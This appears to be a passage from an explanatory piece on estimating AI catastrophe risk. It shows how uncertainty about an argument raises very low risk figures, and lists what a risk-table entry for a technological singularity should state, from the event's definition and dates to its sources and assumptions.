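P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Someone might have an argument that puts the risk from AI at 0.01%, and be 99% sure the argument is right. If the risk would be 5% when the argument is wrong, the total is 0.0099% + 0.05%, or about 0.06%. Most of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A person defending a figure as low as LeCun's would need to be extremely confident in the reasoning, or think the risk is small even if the reasoning is wrong.

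High estimates also change, but proportionally less. If an argument for a 90% risk has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the total is 73%. The method's weakness is that the risk remaining if the argument fails is itself a guess, and a high guess can make almost any far-fetched hazard look serious. The method is most useful for checking very small estimates, including those for natural hazards.

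### What a good entry should state

A compiler who decides to include a singularity should give the reader enough information to disagree with the number. A sound entry would state:

- **The event.** It should define the singularity and give a threshold for the catastrophe, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, extinction, or a permanent loss of human control.
- **The dates.** "By the end of 2046" is better than "within twenty years", and the entry should say whether it counts harm that comes later from a singularity before that date.
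- **Both probabilities.** Readers need the chance of a singularity and the chance of catastrophe if one occurs, as well as their product.
- **The range and its source.** The entry should name who gave the estimates, when and by what method, and should not reduce a wide disagreement to its midpoint.
- **The assumptions about policy.** An estimate that assumes companies go as fast as they can needs a different label from one that allows for regulation or a pause.
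- **What it includes.** The compiler should say whether the figure covers AI catastrophes without a singularity, overlaps with the rows for war and pandemics, or subtracts any risks that AI might reduce.
- **The kind of evidence.** A mark beside the figure should distinguish a judgement from a frequency based on physical records.

If the table has an annual column, the compiler should label the AI figure as an average over the period.
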